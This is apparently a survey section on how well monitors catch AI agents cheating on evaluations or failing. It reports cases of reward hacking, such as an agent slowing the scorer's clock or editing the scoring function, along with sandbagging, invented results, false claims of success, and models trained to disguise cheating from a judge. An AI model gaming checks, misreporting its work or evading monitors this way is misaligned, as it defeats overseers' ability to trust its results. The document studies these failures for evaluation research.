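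A monitor's catch rate can vary even when its false-positive rate is fixed. Hall and Thompson found that the strongest monitors, at 5% false positives on METR's labelled transcripts, caught nearly all cheating but only around 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Some monitors rank traces well overall but have no useful threshold at a low false-positive rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) credits this finding to PrefixGuard, a set of monitors for unfinished traces.

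The 5% holds only for the sample on which the evaluator set the threshold. The true rate may be higher because of sampling error, and a new judge, prompt or type of task needs a new threshold. The judge's performance can also change when a model is trained on its verdicts. Wong and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a penalty whenever the judge flagged an answer, and the model learned to make its cheating look innocent. Among cheating answers, 29% had an explanation after the code when the model was trained with the judge, compared with 5% without it, and 21% printed labelled test cases, compared with 5%.

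Monitors simulated by randomly flipping some correct labels suppressed cheating, even at 70% accuracy, at least as well as real monitors that had equal or higher accuracy before training. This is because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to exploit. Evaluators don't usually train the agents they test, but a developer who tunes an agent to raise its screened score could similarly teach it to exploit the screen's mistakes.

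### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that accounts for random variation in the calibration sample. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the CRC monitor. While a language model writes an answer, a second model scores each step for how likely the answer is to be correct or safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold, and the evaluator can then stop the run.

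To set the threshold, the evaluator needs $n$ valid runs and a limit $\epsilon$ on the false-alarm rate. For each possible threshold, let $k$ be the number of those runs in which at least one step would raise an alarm. The method picks the strictest threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon.$$

The 1 added to the numerator counts the next valid run as if it were a false alarm. With 200 valid runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold can flag at most nine of them, compared with ten under a plain 5% cut-off. Because $k$ counts whole runs, the limit already accounts for repeated checks within each run.

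The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration samples the evaluator might have drawn. A particular sample of 200 could easily give a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 8%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps the rate under the limit with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. It computes an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate at each threshold and requires that bound to be below the limit. The two versions compare as follows in a few worked cases.

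| | Limit holds on average | Limit holds with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms allowed among 200 valid runs, 5% limit | 9 | 3 |
| Fewest valid runs needed for a 5% limit | 19 | 59 |
| Fewest valid runs needed for a 1% limit | 99 | 299 |

With fewer runs than that, no threshold can meet the limit, however good the monitor is. On a hard benchmark, where few attempts succeed, an evaluator may struggle to collect 59 successes, let alone 299.

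Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems and harmful conversations. The average false-alarm rate stayed within the limit, but the catch rate varied much more. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, reports that at a 20% limit the CRC monitor caught about 80% of wrong solutions by a small model, Mistral-7B, after reading roughly 35% of the reasoning. It caught almost all harmful outputs in one dataset, where the scoring model had been trained for this kind of detection, but only 32% in another, where the scoring model was a general-purpose safety filter.

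Schirmer and colleagues tried replacing the scoring model with Mistral's own confidence in each word, which costs almost nothing to collect. At a limit of about 30%, this cut the monitor's catch rate from over 90% to around 50%.

An evaluator can instead apply the same calculation to bad runs to limit misses, which may suit a cheating screen with a large $H$. The false-alarm rate then depends on the monitor's quality. Conformal risk control requires false alarms to rise steadily as the screen gets stricter, which may not happen when several settings change at once. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes an alternative, Learn then Test, which tests each candidate setting separately and corrects for the number of tests.

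All these limits assume that the calibration runs and future runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that they don't differ systematically. A new agent, a new set of tasks or an updated scoring model can break this assumption. So can longer runs, which give the score more chances to fall below the threshold. A change only in the share of runs that are valid doesn't affect the limits, because the false-alarm rate is calculated over valid runs alone. The limits also apply to valid runs as a whole, so the rate for one kind of run can be much higher. If a tenth of valid runs are of an unusual kind, and the monitor flags half of those and no other valid runs, the overall false-alarm rate is still 5%.

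### Stopping a run by betting

The CRC monitor can end a run because of one bad step. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead accumulates evidence across steps. Its monitor is a set of rules, learned from finished runs, that either fire or don't at each step. No language model reads the trace, though one helped propose the events that the rules refer to, such as tool errors, repeated actions and edits.

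The method decides when to stop a run by keeping a score that starts at 1, rises at each step where the rules fire, and falls at each step where they don't. It stops the run if the score reaches a set level. The rises and falls are sized so that the score doesn't grow on average if the rules fire no more often than a reference rate. If that holds for runs that would succeed, the score in such a run has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

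In the experiment, the reference rate was 78% and the stopping level was 100. With the stake that Chen and colleagues chose, each firing raises the account by about 6.5% and each step without one cuts it by about 23%. The rules have to fire at least 73 times before a run can stop. For a run to stop at step 500, the last one allowed, they must have fired on about 83% of all steps.

The agent ran on a small model, Ministral 3 8B, and tried to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The researchers learned the rules from 180 runs and tested them on 120 others. The method stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, and it saved 34.5% of the tokens.

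Stopping 32 runs raised the success rate from 18.3% of all runs to 21.6% of the runs that continued, but it reduced the number of successes from 22 to 19. For each success lost, the stops saved as many tokens as about 14 average runs use, and tokens used per success fell by 24%. Three of the 32 stopped runs would have succeeded, so by the rule for failure screens, the stops were worthwhile if finishing a stopped run would have cost more than about 9% of what a success is worth.

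The false-discard rate was 13.6%, but with only 22 successes the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 35%. The 1% figure from the betting argument doesn't account for error in the reference rate, which is itself an estimate. Chen and colleagues chose that rate so that up to 10% of successful training runs could exceed the level used to set it, and they proved a bound that also allows for chance variation in the training data. With only 34 successful training runs, a simplified form of that bound can't guarantee a false-discard rate below about 37% at 95% confidence, even under favourable assumptions.

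The proof lets the researchers learn and calibrate the rules on the same runs, which helps when successes are scarce. It assumes that future successes are exchangeable with past successes, and future failures with past failures. A change in the success rate alone therefore doesn't affect the guarantee, but a different agent or a different kind of bug could void it. The learned rules must also be stable, meaning that leaving out one training run barely changes how often they fire. Chen and colleagues split a single benchmark at random and used the same agent throughout, so their test doesn't show how well the method works with a new agent.

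## How often cheating screens are wrong

Several research groups have compared monitors' verdicts on agents' work with labels from human reviewers or from replaying the run. The monitors flagged from under 1% to over 60% of the valid work. Most of the researchers recorded the flags without discarding anything, so these false-discard rates are the share of valid work that a screen would have discarded.

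### Catch rates with false flags held at 5%

METR built MALT because it had begun using monitors in its own evaluations and had no labelled runs to test them on. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. In 103 of them, the agent cheated without being told to. People also read 1,014 runs and confirmed they were benign, and METR tested its monitors only on runs that people had reviewed.

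The monitors read each transcript in pieces and scored it from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of runs during an evaluation, or about 51 of the benign runs in MALT. At that false-alarm rate, the best monitor, GPT-5, caught 87% of the cheating and 78% of the sandbagging. With only 103 cheating runs, the true catch rate for cheating could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 93%. The 5% reflects how many flags METR could review and doesn't measure how often GPT-5 is wrong.

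Some of the misses were obvious cheats. In one run, the agent was supposed to make a GPU program faster. It replaced the scorer's clock with one that ran at a thousandth of normal speed and described this in a comment as a "performance trick". The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't tampered with any timers.

The test was also fairly easy because METR compared cheating runs with entirely benign ones, leaving runs with other odd behaviour, such as giving up early, for a harder version. METR had also found many of the cheats through anomalous scores and searches for words like "hack" and "exploit". Cheats found this way are probably easier for a monitor to spot.

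A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated the test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The strongest monitors now caught nearly all the cheating at the same 5%. In one case, the agent had edited the function that scored its work so that every submission passed, and all the models flagged this as cheating. But trying to catch every case still produced more and more false alarms. Hall and Thompson consider the monitors very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not good enough where nearly every case has to be caught.

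Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. A different prompt might have worked, but Hall and Thompson wanted to stay close to METR's original. Anyone running a screen needs a rule for refusals, since counting them as flags discards valid work and counting them as passes lets cheating through.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) uses a small network instead of a large language model to detect cheating. The network has about 14 million parameters and took 15 hours to train on a laptop. It turns each trace into 128 numbers, from which a simple classifier predicts whether the agent cheated. The traces came from *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of command-line tasks with scorers that agents can exploit. On 690 traces from tasks held out of training, the detector caught 83% of cheats at a 5% false-positive rate, compared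 with 71% for the collection's language-model judge. By a rough estimate, the detector's electricity costs a millionth of a dollar per trace, while a call to GPT-5.4 costs about a cent.

This comparison probably makes the small detector look better than it is, because the detector, unlike the judge, had trained on the same collection. The cheating agents had also been prompted to cheat, and a language model had then rewritten their messages to hide this. The honest traces weren't rewritten, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise rewritten text. When Belenky and colleagues removed the agents' reasoning and kept only tool calls and terminal output, the catch rate fell to 8.5%. A second detector, trained on traces stripped in this way, caught 23%.

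Language-model judges rely on the reasoning too, though less heavily. GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the cheats in *Terminal Wrench* with the original reasoning and 44% without it, again at a 5% false-positive rate. The honest traces kept their reasoning in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would flag more honest work if all traces lacked reasoning. On MALT, METR found that hiding the reasoning had little effect on how many cheats were caught, but few of the cheating runs had visible reasoning to hide.

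### Two wrong flags among twelve honest traces

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate monitor called HackDetect. It looks for cases where the benchmark left a shortcut open, the agent used it, and the scorer gave credit for the result. A filter first picks out suspicious passages and files. GPT-5.5 then judges each one, and a final check rejects findings whose citations don't match the records.

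The researchers hand-labelled 53 traces from Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific problems. In 38, the agent had found the paper the problem was based on and copied its solution. In 12, it had derived the answer itself. In the other three, it had answered from memory, which HackDetect isn't designed to catch.

HackDetect flagged 29 of the 38 copied solutions and 2 of the 12 genuine ones. Its recall, or catch rate, was therefore 0.76, and its false-discard rate was 17%. Its precision was still 0.94 (29 of 31 flags were right) because three-quarters of the traces were cheats.

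Twelve honest traces are also too few to estimate the false-discard rate precisely. Two of the 12 were falsely flagged, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 48.4%.

If one trace in ten were a cheat and the screen still caught 76% of cheats, a false-discard rate of 17% would mean that about two-thirds of the discarded traces were valid. At the ends of the interval for the false-discard rate, that share would be 20% or 85%, so an evaluator couldn't tell from this test whether most of the screen's discards would be correct.

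HackDetect also matched all 21 human labels on traces from another benchmark, MLS-Bench. In some of these, the agent had opened a held-out file but hadn't used it in its submission, which made them a good test of whether HackDetect would wrongly flag valid work. But even if all 21 traces had been honest, a perfect result would be compatible with a false-discard rate of up to 16%.

### When people check only the flagged work

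Reviewing every trace is expensive, so researchers often look only at the ones a detector flagged. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) is a set of 154 hard programming-contest problems in which agents can easily cheat, for example by copying expected answers out of a test file. The three researchers gave seven language models each problem and the final program, without the trace, and asked whether the program cheated. They compared the models' verdicts with their own on 308 submissions from two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

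Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning their tests rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's rules. On the other 145, GPT-5 missed no known cheats and wrongly flagged one program out of about 286 valid ones, or 0.35%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably below 2%. The main text describes the flagged program as a legitimate solution that GPT-5 called a heuristic because it had an adjustable parameter. The appendix seems to describe the same error as a heuristic solution that GPT-5 mistook for cheating.

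GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors on these problems, but there were only about four cheats to find. The oldest judge, GPT-3.5, missed four.

The ambiguous problems were much harder to judge. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 2 of about 11 valid programs and missed 2 cheats. Both misses were on abc397_d, a problem with an incorrect test case. An agent could pass only by producing the wrong answer that the test required. The judges didn't see the tests, so the code could have looked like an honest mistake.

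Gabor and colleagues counted these programs as cheats but call the case debatable. They report that GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 cheats overall (16.7%), although the counts in their table imply 11 cheats for every judge. If abc397_d didn't count as cheating, GPT-5 would have no known misses.

The catch rates count only known cheats. The researchers reviewed 27 problems, including every one that a model or automatic check had flagged, and spot-checked some of the rest. They assumed that the other unflagged programs were honest. A few hidden cheats among 286 programs would barely change the false-discard rate, but just three would lower GPT-5's catch rate on the unambiguous problems from 100% to 57%.

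In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had two judges inspect the source code of 453 GPU kernels that language models had written. All 453 ran faster than the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Tests on several kinds of input had already removed many kernels that took shortcuts.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 flagged the same six kernels. The researchers examined them and judged four to be real hacks. The other two had fixed a loop's length to match the benchmark's dimensions, which is normal in kernel programming, though elsewhere the paper calls all six "residual reward hacks". GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34 kernels, and Claude alone flagged eight.

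Whether those 42 flags were wrong depends on what counts as cheating. According to Zhang and colleagues, most of GPT-5.5's extra flags concerned unusual inputs, such as values that aren't numbers, and Claude's concerned faulty algebra that happened to give acceptable outputs. They don't think GPT-5.5's extra flags caught intentional exploits. But the prompt asked whether each kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs, and many of the flagged kernels weren't.

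If only the four confirmed hacks were bad, a screen using GPT-5.5 would discard 36 of 449 valid kernels, or 8%. If all 42 disputed flags were also right, it would discard only 2 of 407, or 0.5%. A screen that discarded kernels only when both judges flagged them would lose two valid kernels in either case. It would catch all four hacks in the first case but only 4 of 46 in the second. Both calculations treat the 405 kernels that neither judge flagged as valid.

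### A verdict of "needs review"

Some monitors can also refer a run for review instead of judging whether the agent cheated. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), agents try to improve on the methods in published AI research, and each run can take up to 24 hours. Afterwards, an inspection agent running on GPT-5 examines the logs and changed files and labels the run "pass", "suspicious" or "needs review". The researchers checked all 15 "suspicious" verdicts and found them correct. The flagged runs included some in which the agent had invented results or copied files from an earlier run.

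According to the text, the inspector examined 46 runs. The accompanying table lists 48 runs but only 46 verdicts, six of them on test cases that the researchers created to tune the prompt. The other 40 verdicts, on ordinary runs, were 13 passes, 11 "suspicious" and 16 "needs review".

Garikaparthi and colleagues also describe the inspector's mistakes in two different ways. In the text, they report a "high False Negative Rate (marking benign for review)". A false negative would normally be a missed cheat, but the words in brackets describe honest runs that the inspector didn't clear. In the table's caption, they instead write that some cheating may have gone unflagged. These are opposite errors, and the paper doesn't give a count for either.

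If the inspector were used as a screen, discarding only "suspicious" runs would have caused no known false discards. Also discarding the 16 "needs review" runs would have thrown out 16 of 29 valid runs, or 55%, assuming those 16 and the 13 passes were all honest. Claude Code and Codex would have been affected most, since 14 of their 17 combined runs received "needs review" and none received "suspicious".

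### Honest failures that look like cheating

An honest agent can also get a score it doesn't deserve. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task to test whether monitors can tell this from cheating. The agent has to check orders against delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by marking orders it never checked or by removing them from the list. But it can also check every order honestly, get several wrong and still receive a perfect score.

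Kezendirane labelled the runs by replaying them and working out what the score would have been without the forbidden step. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced 60 runs, including 14 with attempts to cheat, 35 honest failures and nine honest successes. Three language models and a simple program then judged the runs. The smallest model had the same evidence as the others but caught only two cheats with one prompt and none with another, so it isn't in the table.

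| Monitor | Cheats caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | Honest successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt listing two forbidden actions | 13 | 20 | 4 of 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt defining cheating by its effect on the score | 4 | 0 | 0 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt defining cheating by its effect on the score | 9 | 1 | 0 of 9 |
| Program with two fixed rules | 14 | 1 | 0 of 9 |

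Changing the prompt took Llama from flagging more than half of the honest failures to flagging none, but Llama then missed most of the cheats. Gemini did better on the two measures combined. The program did best, though its rules describe exactly the two kinds of cheating in the test.

The results changed again when the agent cheated in a way that no prompt named, by adding extra orders to raise its score. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs, even though it usually described the action correctly. Llama flagged all 25 cheating runs and none of 25 similar honest ones, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened. When Kezendirane gave Llama extra structured evidence, it also flagged 15 of the honest runs. A clean result on one set of inputs is therefore weak evidence that a monitor understands what it is judging.

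*BenchShield* (2026) reports the worst result. A language model received the task, the trace and the outcome, but no records from the scoring system. The reported percentages fit a test with 40 cheating traces and 40 honest ones. When each verdict was the majority of three readings, the model missed 26 of the cheating traces and flagged 25 of the honest ones.

Its average accuracy of 36% is worse than guessing on an evenly split set. Accuracy that far below chance suggests the model and the labelers disagreed systematically about what counted as cheating. The labelers used evidence such as the scorer's source code, which the model couldn't see.

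### The error rates side by side

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals for the false-discard rate, and they account only for the number of valid cases.

| Study and monitor | Source of truth | Valid work flagged | Cheats caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: GPT-5 | People reviewed all runs used | 5%, by choice of threshold | 87% |
| Hall and Thompson: best newer models | METR's labels | 5%, by choice of threshold | Nearly all |
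| Belenky and colleagues: small trained detector | Labels supplied with *Terminal Wrench* | 5%, by choice of threshold | 83% |
| Shao and colleagues: HackDetect with GPT-5.5 | Hand labels | 2 of 12 (2–48%) | 29 of 38 |
| Gabor and colleagues: GPT-5, unambiguous problems | People reviewed flagged programs and a few others | 1 of about 286 (0–2%) | All of about 4 known |
| Gabor and colleagues: GPT-5, ambiguous problems | Same | 2 of about 11 (2–52%) | About 5 of 7 known |
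| Garikaparthi and colleagues: GPT-5 inspector | Manual review of verdicts | None known for "suspicious"; up to 16 of 29 with "needs review" | Unknown |
| Zhang and colleagues: GPT-5.5 | Manual review of the six kernels that both judges flagged | 0.5% or 8%, depending on the definition | Unknown |
| Kezendirane: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Replay of every run | 1 of 44 (0–12%) | 9 of 14 |
| *BenchShield*: language model without scorer records | Labels based on traces and scorer evidence | 25 of 40 (46–77%) | 14 of 40 |

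### Why the rates can't be pooled

Pooling the counts gives an overall rate that doesn't describe any screen someone could use and that depends heavily on one small study, BenchShield. Across HackDetect, GPT-5 on EvilGenie, Gemini on Kezendirane's task and the model in BenchShield, there are 31 false flags among about 393 valid cases, or 8%. Without BenchShield, there are 6 among 353, or 1.7%.

The share of flags that are right is even less suitable for pooling, because it depends on how common cheating is in the sample. HackDetect's flags were right 94% of the time on a sample in which three-quarters of the traces were cheats. Gabor and colleagues also cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which 18 of 789 runs were cheats. METR's monitor had a false-positive rate of 4.6%, far below HackDetect's 17%, and missed 16.7% of the cheats. By those figures, it correctly flagged 15 runs and wrongly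 flagged about 35, so only 30% of its flags were right.

The studies also define cheating differently. In EvilGenie, many programs used heuristics, such as solving small cases properly and always answering zero for large ones. GPT-5 marked 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as cheating in the strict sense, but 25.3% when heuristics counted. HackDetect's definition is broader in another way, because it can flag an agent that finds a published solution through a permitted web search. An evaluator who wants to discard only runs that broke the rules would regard some of those flags as false discards.

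Honest work also varies in how easy it is to recognise. A contest program is short, and its purpose is clear from the problem statement. Gabor and colleagues suggest this may be why GPT-5 wrongly flagged only about 1% of their submissions overall, compared with 4.6% in METR's longer and more complex tasks. Kezendirane's honest failures are even harder to recognise as honest, since they produce the same undeserved scores as cheating. A screen tested mostly on tidy successes would show a lower false-discard rate than it would have on a difficult benchmark, where most honest attempts fail.

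Some labels are less reliable than others. Unchecked passes mostly distort the catch rate, as in EvilGenie, but they can also distort the false-discard rate when cheats are common among them. MALT also includes 8,229 unreviewed runs that METR presumed benign, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If METR had used these runs as its honest sample, a perfect monitor could have appeared to flag up to about 6% of valid work.

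## How often failure screens are wrong

Researchers have checked failure screens on thousands of traces, using benchmark scorers to determine whether each attempt succeeded. Some screens use the record of a finished run to assess whether it worked, while others monitor a run in progress and stop it when it seems bound to fail.

### Judging finished runs

Agents often claim success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that it has paid a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. The customer-service benchmark tau2-bench compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so Advani could check the agents' claims in 9,876 traces. The agent failed in 1,730 of these. It claimed success in 616 of the failures, admitted failure or handed over to a human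 in 753, and was unclear in the rest.

Advani then asked five language models to tell about 95 false successes from about 105 real ones. Advani tested each model with five prompts, including one that left out the agent's closing message and one that supplied a checklist. Three of the models were also tested with a prompt that included the official task specification, which the agents had never seen. The best AUROC was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, and many of the other combinations of model and prompt scored close to chance. A simple classifier that counts words and gives more weight to rare ones reached about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't trained on.

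Advani also compares the classifier with Sonnet when each flags 10% of traces. The classifier caught 72% of false successes and Sonnet caught 13%. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the two figures appear to come from different mixes of traces. The flag rate, the catch rate and the share of flags that were right imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's traces and 45% of Sonnet's. At 45%, flagging 10% of traces can catch at most about 22% of the false successes.

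Comparing false-discard rates is fairer, and the classifier is still far better. By the same arithmetic, it flagged about 5% of real successes and caught 72% of false ones, while Sonnet flagged about 8% and caught 13%. If Sonnet kept those rates when only 7% of the traces were false successes, about nine in ten of the traces it discarded would be valid.

The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled traces from the same benchmark. It may also have learned which kinds of task rarely produce false successes. Only 15 of the 616 false successes came from telecom tasks, but 44% of the real successes did, so a rule that flagged every conversation outside telecom would have an AUROC of 0.71. This imbalance probably doesn't explain most of the classifier's lead, because the classifier scored 0.834 on the judges' sample, which Advani had balanced across domains. But its AUROC dropped to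 about 0.67 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

This test didn't include honest failures, which an ordinary failure screen also has to catch. The judges consistently rated honest failures as more likely to be failures than the false successes, so they are easier to catch. A judge's AUROC over all failures would therefore probably be higher than 0.64.

Advani repeated the study on 1,879 traces from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps for email, payments and shopping. The best judge reached 0.54, and a classifier that used only the sequence of app calls reached 0.95. However, all of these attempts had failed. The judges had to separate agents that claimed success from agents that reported failure, so the scores don't measure how much valid work the judges would discard.

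Other judges have also been lenient towards failed work. *Terminal-World* (2026) gave four language models 300 traces that had failed the automatic tests, and the models rated between 63% and 70% of them as completed. The paper treats this as evidence that most steps in those traces were sound. Some of the tests may have been too strict, but judges that accept confident claims would produce the same result.

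Judges can be much too strict when asked to find mistakes. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, asked language models to mark the first mistake in coding runs. The newest judges marked mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs. Agents often make mistakes and recover, so a screen that discarded every run with a marked mistake would have lost nearly all of these successful runs. Even in failed runs, 66% of the marked steps didn't lower the agent's chance of success, as estimated by restarting the agent from different points.

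### An auditor that recomputes the result

Language models have done better when they could check an agent's claims against its files. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce the main results of 100 machine-learning papers. For each paper, the researchers set one target number in advance, such as 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images, and a tolerance around it. An auditor running on Claude Sonnet 5 then graded each run from 0 to 10, and a grade of 8 or more counted as a reproduction.

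The auditor must treat the agent's report as unverified claims. It traces each reported number to the command that produced it and checks that the agent ran the right experiment on the right data. If the logs aren't enough to verify a result, the auditor writes its own script to recompute the score from the saved outputs, but it never repeats the experiment.

Three people graded the 396 runs that had started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's grades. The auditor's verdicts agreed with theirs at an *F1* of 0.82. F1 combines precision $P$, here the share of the auditor's accepted runs that the human graders also accepted, with recall $R$, the share of the graders' accepted runs that the auditor accepted:

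$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. If the graders had accepted 73 of the 396 runs, an auditor that accepted every run would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.31.

"Positive" here means success, so the false-discard rate is $1-R$, which can't be calculated from F1 alone. The auditor accepted 73 runs, so an F1 of 0.82 means that the graders accepted between 51 and 105.

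| Runs the human graders accepted | Valid runs the auditor rejected | Invalid runs the auditor accepted | False-discard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 22 | 0% |
| 73 | 13 | 13 | 18% |
| 105 | 32 | 0 | 30% |

A screen built on this auditor could therefore discard anywhere from none to nearly a third of valid reproductions. The graders may also be wrong, and because only one person graded each run, we don't know how often two graders would have agreed.

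RECLAIM's 0.82 and Advani's 0.64 are on different scales and can't be compared directly, but the auditor clearly did much better than the tau2-bench judges. It probably helped that the auditor could open files and run code, which let it test the agents' claims. It credited MiniMax-M2.7 with only 10 reproductions when the agent had claimed 43, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 27 when the agent had claimed 19. Extra text alone may not be enough, since giving Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification on tau2-bench didn't improve its best score.

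The auditor's task was also easier in some respects. It had an exact number to look for, and its sample included obvious failures, such as 13 runs that never launched an experiment. Advani's judges, which were older models, had to separate real successes from failures that looked like successes. The human graders used the same rubric and evidence as the auditor, so they may have shared some of its mistakes, whereas tau2-bench checked the database directly.

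### Stopping a run midway

EarlyEval, the system from Shi and colleagues that uses decision trees instead of a language model, predicts the result while the agent is still working. Scoring a step takes well under a millisecond. The method works as follows:

1. **Collect past runs.** The researchers gathered more than 21,000 traces with known outcomes from other agents on the same benchmarks.
2. **Cut them into partial traces.** They cut each trace off after every step and labelled each partial trace with the final outcome of the run.
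3. **Extract features.** These include counts of edits, errors and repeated actions, and the words in the task, the agent's actions and the tools' replies. If the benchmark has a reference solution, the features also measure how much of it the agent has touched.
4. **Train two classifiers.** One predicts success and the other failure. The researchers use held-out runs to convert the scores into probabilities.
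5. **Watch a new agent.** Both classifiers update their predictions after every step. If either probability reaches its threshold, the run stops and the prediction becomes its score. Otherwise the agent continues to the end.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on agents it hadn't been trained on. TerminalBench combines many models with many scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools), so they tested new models and new scaffolds separately.

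| Benchmark and threshold | Steps saved | Predicted successes that were right | Predicted failures that were right | Average change in an agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 0.95 | 26.0% | 93.9% | 96.7% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new model, 0.90 | 25.4% | 82.7% | 89.4% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new scaffold, 0.85 | 17.7% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon, 0.90 | 23.0% | None predicted | 96.6% | 0.9 points |

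Shi and colleagues report saving 13% to 26% of steps, at 89% to 97% accuracy. The 13% figure comes from using only the failure classifier on TerminalBench with a new scaffold, where predictions of success were unreliable.

The change in success rate understates the number of mistakes, because a failure recorded as a success can offset a success recorded as a failure. On SWE-bench Verified, the system stopped about 35% of runs and misjudged about 5% of those, so 1.7% of all runs received the wrong result. When the failure classifier is used alone, every mistake is a success recorded as a failure. On TerminalBench with a new model, that classifier stopped 19.3% of runs and misjudged 10.6% of those, or about 2% of all runs.

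Strong agents can lose more points than average because screening can stop more runs that would have succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 with the OpenHands scaffold lost 4.6 points in that test, compared with an average loss of 2.0. Shi and colleagues recommend the method for repeated tests during development but advise running agents to the end for any score that will be published.

They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to do the same job on SWE-bench Verified. It stopped 18.7% of runs and was right in 90.7% of those cases. It wrongly stopped about as many runs as the decision trees did, but stopped only about half as many overall. The model must also reread the trace at every step, which reduces the saving.

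*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure with a small neural network that updates its estimate after each step. A language model helps write the program that extracts information from the traces, but no language model runs during monitoring. The researchers set the alarm threshold aiming to flag no more than about 10% of successful runs. Averaged over different warning periods, the monitor caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark.

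A screen that catches most failures still saves little money if its alarms come late. An older method from business-process monitoring also caught most failures on three of the four benchmarks, but its alarms came just before the runs ended. Huang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without any training for the task, to judge 200 partial traces. It ranked them no better than a basic statistical method that looks for unusual activity.

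*BAGEN* (2026) stops a run as soon as the agent's own model predicts that the task has become impossible. This saved 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs with GPT-5.2, at a false-abort rate of 6.6%, and 28% with Claude Opus, at a rate of 2.2%. Across models, the success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The 6.6% is probably a share of successful runs, because if it were a share of all runs, GPT-5.2's success rate would have fallen by more than 4.2 points.

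Other systems let the evaluator choose the rate of false discards in advance. For example, *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang et al., 2026) sets its thresholds to keep 90% of the runs that would eventually succeed. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) fixes the share of successful coding runs that it may abort, then tries to catch as many failures as possible. It also restarts the runs it abandons, so a wrongly stopped attempt gets another chance. An evaluator who reports single-attempt results can't count a success that came after a restart.

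### Failing runs and hard tasks

Most tests of failure prediction pool attempts at many tasks, which can make a predictor look better than it is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent tried each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor doesn't use the traces and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 10% or 90%. Its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90, although it can't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

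If a screen used this predictor and dropped every attempt at the hard task, nine of its ten discards would be correct, and it would keep nine of the agent's ten successes. But the one success it discarded would be the only evidence that the agent could solve the hard task.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues looked for this effect in large collections of runs in which the same agent had attempted the same task several times. AUROC compares pairs of one failure and one success, and over 99.93% of the pairs came from different tasks or different agents. A predictor that used only each agent's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of up to 0.945. When the researchers compared only attempts by the same agent at the same task, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55, little or no better than guessing. The monitors did better later in the run, when stopping saves less, and on weaker agents.

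In replays of the runs under a fixed token budget, stopping runs early helped only when the monitor's AUROC within a task was at least about 0.84 to 0.93. Using the failure rates to decide which tasks should get more attempts worked better than stopping individual runs.

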